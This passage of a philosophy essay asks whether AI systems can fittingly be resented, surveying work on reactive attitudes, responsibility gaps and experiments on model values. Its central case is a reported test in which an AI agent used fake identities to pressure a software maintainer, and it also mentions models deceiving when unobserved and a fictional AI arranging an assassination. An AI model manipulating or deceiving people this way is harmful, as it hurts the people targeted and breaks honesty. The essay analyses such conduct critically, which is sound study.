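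Parts of Tollon's argument are out of date. When asked why it recommended a treatment, a language model can now compare side effects and concede a good objection. That looks like a justification. Tollon can reply that the model's answer doesn't express any judgement that guided the recommendation. He may be right, but he can no longer support this by saying that AI systems provide only technical explanations. Similarly, a model can list the people a plan would hurt and then change the plan, so he needs to show that this doesn't count as weighing their interests. He adds that it is enough for his argument that no AI system is conscious yet, but he doesn't explain why a system would have to be conscious to have regard for someone.

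De Ruiter reads Tigard's *Artificial Moral Responsibility* (2021) as exempting AI systems because they can't display good or ill will. Gogoshin's *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* (2021) reads Tigard as allowing that a machine can be responsible in some respects. The two readings are compatible. Tigard uses Shoemaker's three senses of responsibility, so he can say that a machine is answerable without being accountable, and resentment goes with accountability. In a later clarification, he grants that AI systems are too different in kind from human beings to share their sort of responsibility.

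### Attitudes and emotions without consciousness

In *Robots and reactive attitudes*, Antill (2024) argues that functionally sophisticated AI systems might be appropriate objects of reactive attitudes such as love even if they lack consciousness. He in effect denies that a system must be conscious to show good or ill will. As de Ruiter explains, Antill understands an AI system's attitudes as structuring principles that align its values, beliefs, goals, will and behaviour. On this view, an agent that consistently sacrificed people's interests to its own goals could show disregard for those people without feeling anything.

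This is plausible up to a point. A man can disregard his wife for years without any particular feeling, and she can resent him for it. But disregarding someone requires the capacity to consider them. Everything a chess program does is aimed at winning, and it can't consider whether its opponent is enjoying the game, so it doesn't disregard him. Antill's structuring principles would therefore need to include some capacity to take account of other people's interests, which the system then fails to use.

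Love is also a favourable example for him, because a mother can love a baby who understands no demands. A system could therefore be a fitting object of love and still fail the third premise.

Dong An, whose argument de Ruiter also summarises, holds that AI systems can take part in the exchange of reactive attitudes because emotions are functional states, which we identify by what they do. Guilt, for instance, might be whatever state makes someone own up to hurting another person, make amends and behave differently. Vaidya's *Can machines have emotions?* (2024) gives this view some support. Vaidya rejects the common argument that machines can't have emotions because they can't have feelings, but doesn't claim to have shown decisively that they can have emotions.

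*Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* takes the opposite view, arguing that it is irrational to praise or censure something that isn't conscious, because these responses make sense only for beings that can experience states such as pride and shame. This explains why scolding a chatbot seems pointless. But scolding can be pointless and still fit its target, as when a widow rages at her dead husband about his debts, so the argument is incomplete without a reason why disregard requires feeling.

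A different objection to An applies even if emotions are functional states. A chatbot that writes "I'm so sorry, I should have been more careful" has produced one of the usual effects of guilt. If it makes the same mistake in the next conversation, whatever produced the apology didn't have guilt's other usual effects. A system therefore needs much more than the right words to meet An's standard.

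### Whether good behaviour is enough

Gogoshin rejects the first premise, arguing that anything that can reliably behave as its society's moral rules require is morally responsible, whatever goes on inside it.

Gogoshin's argument starts from the effects of blame. Suppose a man breaks a promise to help a friend move house because he stays in a bar to watch a match, and his friend resents him. Breaking the promise would have been wrong even if the friend hadn't minded. According to Gogoshin, resentment makes wrongdoing unpleasant for the wrongdoer, so people are more likely to keep the rules. It acts directly on their behaviour but not on their ability to respond to moral reasons. Our practices of blame therefore detect and train good behaviour, and a robot that reliably behaves well meets their requirements, even if it lacks full moral autonomy and the rights of a person. Gogoshin adds that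 a stricter standard would probably exclude many people who now belong to the moral community.

Learning about people's wills from their behaviour doesn't mean that we resent the behaviour itself. If a woman treads on a man's hand, he reacts differently once he learns that it was an accident, although her foot came down in the same place either way. Ho's *Moral Difference between Humans and Robots* likewise draws on Strawson to argue that robots could behave as well as humans and still differ from them morally. Gogoshin's account of blame resembles the optimist's and has the same fault. If a man breaks a promise to a friend because of a match, the friend's anger may well make him more reliable, but the friend is angry because the man cared more about the match than about his promise.

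The account also fits resentment of machines badly. A robot that always follows the rules gives people nothing to resent, and one that constantly breaks them is too unreliable to be responsible. This leaves room for resentment only when a normally well-behaved machine breaks a rule, but that is when people are most likely to suspect a malfunction.

*Could a robot flirt?* gives people's reactions even more authority, proposing that machines count as autonomous when members of the moral community adopt reactive attitudes to what they do. If being a fitting target of resentment worked the same way, Chloe's anger would help make her companion a fitting target. But the village that resented people with Tourette's syndrome was wrong about them no matter how many villagers joined in, and users could be wrong about chatbots in the same way.

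### Machines with an inner life

Smith and Vickers (2021), in *Statistically responsible artificial intelligences*, accept the exemption argument for present systems but not for every possible one. They distinguish "weak" AI, which mimics human behaviour but has no will, from "strong" AI, which behaves like a normal agent and has an inner life. They think only a strong AI could be responsible, and that it would also need to be capable of reactive attitudes itself, recognise other people's as demands for regard, and respond to those demands.

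Their example of an AI that would fall short is Winston, a character in Dan Brown's novel *Origin*. Winston arranges the public assassination of its owner because that is the most efficient way to publicise his announcement. Winston is clever, but it has no empathy and can't grasp what is wrong with the plan.

A target of resentment may not need to be able to feel resentment. A woman who never minds how others treat her might still be careless of their feelings, and they could reasonably resent her for it. To be a fitting target, she needs to be able to show regard for others, whether or not she demands it for herself.

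Smith and Vickers adopt Hieronymi's idea that the required capacities are those statistically ordinary in the moral community. They say weak AI couldn't lower this standard by becoming very common, just as nobody would think it right to blame a three-year-old for murder if 55 per cent of the world's population were three or younger.

That is surely right about three-year-olds, but it supports Russell's objection that people are exempt because they lack a capacity, not because they are unusual. Smith and Vickers could answer that only the capacities of full members set the standard, but then they would need another way to decide who is a full member.

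Smith and Vickers also consider the objection that nobody could tell a strong AI from a perfect mimic. They reply that people can't look inside their neighbours either, but still hold them responsible. This comparison is too generous to machines. A neighbour has a brain and a childhood much like one's own, whereas a language model learns from vast amounts of human writing, including apologies, so it could write very good apologies without feeling any remorse. Smith and Vickers themselves recommend healthy scepticism about whether any particular AI system is responsible.

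### Children, psychopaths and companies

When parents tell a five-year-old that it was unkind to break her brother's aeroplane, they help her understand a complaint she only half understands. A user who reproaches a chatbot may be teaching it nothing that will last beyond the conversation. Its developers can retrain it without getting it to understand what was wrong. If a model learned from people's complaints and applied the lesson to new situations, it would be much more like a child.

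An AI agent that manipulates people may seem more like a psychopath, such as the husband who emptied his wife's account. Like him, it may exploit what it knows about someone's fears, but it is less clear whether it understands that the person has anything to lose. A psychopath also wants things for himself, whereas Tollon denies that existing AI systems care about anything.

Companies are a better precedent for holding something non-human responsible. Smith and Vickers discuss the philosopher Deborah Tollefsen, who notes that people blame both tobacco companies and their executives for lying about cigarettes. A company gathers more information than any one member has and makes decisions through its own procedures. Tollefsen argues that it can show ill will and respond to a moral complaint.

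If she is right, a target of resentment may not need an inner life like a human being's. But a company has people in it. When a smoker's widow writes to a tobacco company, someone there can read the letter, understand it and be ashamed. If everyone left and only the procedures remained, it is hard to see how the widow could still reproach the company.

Christian List thinks that a machine could in principle be responsible in much the way a company can. According to Gogoshin's summary of his view, the machine would have to make moral judgements about its options and act on them, obtain the information it needs, and control which option it takes. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* argues that control and knowledge alone would not make a machine a moral agent, so List's case depends on the condition about moral judgement. List suggests that a company can meet this condition through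 compliance departments and ethics committees, but the people in them already understand what it is to wrong someone.

In *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, Altehenger and Menges point out that List's account of holding AI systems responsible leaves out blame. This omission matters because a regulator can fine a company or ban a product without resenting anything.

### What experiments on language models could show

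Experiments can help test the second and third premises. To see whether a language model has stable values, researchers can give it the same choice many times, varying the wording and the order of the options. If its answers vary at random, it probably has no settled attitude, and a cruel remark may reflect little more than the wording of one question. If its answers agree, it has a stable tendency, but that isn't enough for regard, since even a thermostat has stable tendencies. The tendency would count as regard only if it concerned people's interests and guided what the model did as well as what it said. A model could consistently say that honesty is important and still deceive someone when that made a task easier.

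Researchers can also test a model's self-knowledge by altering its internals and checking whether it reports the change correctly. A correct report would suggest that the model was doing more than repeating how humans describe themselves. But ill will doesn't require self-knowledge, since many spiteful people think they are just being frank. Self-knowledge matters more to whether a model could understand a complaint about its conduct and admit what it did.

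Researchers can test for emotion-like states by looking for an internal pattern that appears when a model writes about anger, strengthening it, and seeing whether the model's behavior changes. If it does, the pattern plays part of the role that anger plays in people, which would give An's view some support. This result would not show that the model feels anything, or that it is angry *with* anyone.

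Several such results together would be better evidence of a will. A model might give weight to people's interests in many different situations, even when it had no sign that anyone was checking, and change its conduct when someone explained how it had hurt them. If it then ignored someone's interests, it would be much harder to say that the model was incapable of regard for people.

### The software maintainer

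In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, reported a test in which an AI agent used fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer, someone who looks after a program and decides which changes to accept.

Suppose the maintainer is a woman who has rejected a change the agent proposed. Five apparent strangers then write to tell her that she is arrogant and letting everybody down. She lies awake worrying, and later learns that the agent wrote all five messages. If a person had sent them, her resentment would normally be fitting. The table shows whether the usual excuses apply to the agent.

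| Excuse | What might have happened | Would it excuse the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | The agent was drafting examples of abusive messages and sent them by mistake. | Yes, if it took reasonable care. |
| Ignorance | It took the maintainer for a simulated person. | Yes, unless it had good evidence that she was real. |
| Outside control | An intruder took over its account and sent the messages. | Yes, because they were the intruder's messages. |
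| Necessity | Her program had a dangerous flaw, and only pressure would get it repaired in time. | Only if honest warnings had failed. |
| Threat | The testers said they would delete the agent if she refused the change. | Only if deletion would be a serious loss to it. |
| Forgetting | The agent lost track of an instruction not to deceive anyone. | Only partly, since regard for her should have been enough to stop it. |

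If none of these excuses applies, resentment is out of place only if the agent is exempt.

The plea "It wasn't itself" might apply if the testers had told the agent to play a ruthless character, as a hypnotist might make a guest insult his host. But this plea requires a normal character that the agent departed from, and an agent without stable values may not have one. Delusion might exempt the agent if its whole picture of the situation was fantasy, but one false belief would be ordinary ignorance. Compulsion might exempt it if nothing could make it give up its goal. The testers could check this by telling the agent that the maintainer was ill and seeing whether it stopped sending messages.

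The agent's training might also seem like an unfortunate upbringing, especially if it learned from examples of manipulation. As with Robert Harris, this would exempt the agent from resentment only if it left the agent unable to understand what people owe one another. The fact that designers gave the agent its goals is not enough to exempt it either, since resentment might still fit Professor Plum, whom neuroscientists programmed to be selfish.

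A complete lack of moral sense is a more convincing reason to exempt the agent from resentment. The messages were well suited to upsetting the maintainer, but they don't show that the agent could have treated her distress as a reason to stop. We would normally assume that a man could do this, but we would need evidence that the agent could.

It is tempting to exempt the agent simply because it is a program and couldn't have acted otherwise. *Autonomous Weapons and Reactive Attitudes* contrasts weapons of a "deterministic nature" with free agents, whom people see as targets of gratitude or resentment. But the three senses of "He could have helped" apply to the software agent too:

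- It had the means and the opportunity to send one honest message.
- It would have sent one if it had chosen to, assuming that it makes choices at all.
- It may not have been able to do so with its training, its instructions and everything else in its past exactly the same.

If determinism is true, the last point applies equally to the farmer who refused to tow the car, so it can't explain why resentment fits him and not the agent. The agent may even have what Fischer calls guidance control, if good reasons would have changed what it did. Strawson's later list of conditions explains the difference better. It requires that someone chose in the light of his beliefs, attitudes and preferences, and we have no good evidence that the agent had any attitude towards the maintainer. So her resentment probably doesn't fit, even though the agent had other ways to act.

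### Where the resentment should go

The maintainer may be partly relieved to learn that the five people who seemed to despise her never existed. But she has still lost sleep, and she may not know whom to be angry with.

De Ruiter reports Andrew Rebera's argument that such cases can leave victims morally disoriented. Rebera considers someone hit by a self-driving car. The victim's first reaction is to be angry with the driver, but there is no driver, and it seems odd to resent the car. The designers' choices led to the collision, but they allowed it to happen rather than harming the victim directly. Rebera argues that being unable to make sense of what happened can harm victims further.

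Other philosophers worry that nobody is responsible for some of what machines do. In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon trace the term "responsibility gap" to Andreas Matthias, who introduced it in 2004 for cases where nobody has enough control over a machine's actions to take responsibility for them. Robert Sparrow applied the idea to autonomous weapons in 2007. He argued that a weapon that learns from its surroundings could become too unpredictable for its programmers to be responsible for what it does, without becoming responsible itself. Smith and Vickers accept that a gap exists when a weak AI's makers were not negligent and nobody can predict or explain what it does.

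Johannes Himmelreich replies that a commander who can't control whether a weapon causes a particular harm can still control the risk of that harm. On this view, the testers could be responsible for letting the agent write to strangers even if they couldn't predict what it would write.

Tollon also denies that exempting machines creates a responsibility gap. He points out that when turbulence tips a passenger's drink into someone's lap, nobody is responsible, and this isn't a problem. But he admits that people may be left unsatisfied when their anger at an AI system has no fitting target. He and Rebera can both be right, since a victim can be disoriented even without a responsibility gap.

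Turbulence is a poor comparison for the maintainer's case, however, because people built the agent, gave it a goal and let it contact her. If the testers never considered how it might treat real people, they showed her a disregard that the agent perhaps could not, and she can resent them for it. She can resent the company that built the agent if it knew that the agent deceived people and did nothing. She also has reason to resent anyone who told the agent to get the change accepted by any means. In each case she would resent what these people did or failed to do, not the contempt that the messages seemed to express.

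If everyone took proper care and nobody could have foreseen the messages, no one is a fitting target of resentment. Tollon borrows an example from Bernard Williams of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Tollon says people should not blame the driver, but they still expect him to feel remorse, and he might apologise to the family and try to console them. Similarly, the people who ran the test could explain to the maintainer what happened and apologise, even if she has nothing to forgive.

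People can want someone to blame even when no one deserves it. John Danaher describes a "retribution gap," in which people want to blame someone but can't find a fitting target. Steven Kraaijeveld replies that our intuitions about retribution are a poor guide to who deserves blame. The mock jurors who moved an AI's share of the fault onto the victim show how easily people can blame the wrong party.

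Oimann and Tollon suggest that the dispute about responsibility gaps depends partly on the older question of whether being responsible comes before being held responsible. They found no one among the writers they examined who both held a response-dependent view and accepted a gap. Writers who hold that view, such as Tigard and Mark Coeckelbergh, think responsibility practices can adapt to new technology. It may be sensible to adapt them, for instance by requiring a company to compensate anyone its agent harms. But a rule that makes the company pay doesn't show that anyone there disregarded the maintainer, so it can't make her resentment fitting.

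*Autonomous Weapons and Reactive Attitudes* warns that armies can't rely on autonomous weapons to reduce civilians' resentment of lethal force. If a weapon destroys a man's house, he may resent the commanders who sent it, and his resentment can be fitting whether or not the weapon has a will. He may also think they showed him little regard by letting a machine decide what to attack.

Companies may try to satisfy such complaints by making their systems better at explaining themselves. Tigard calls a system's ability to recognise and respond to people's demands for answers "technological answerability". Tollon warns that companies could use it to gloss over their own failings. If the company that built the agent had it send the maintainer a moving apology, she might feel better, but she still wouldn't know whether anyone at the company had been careless.
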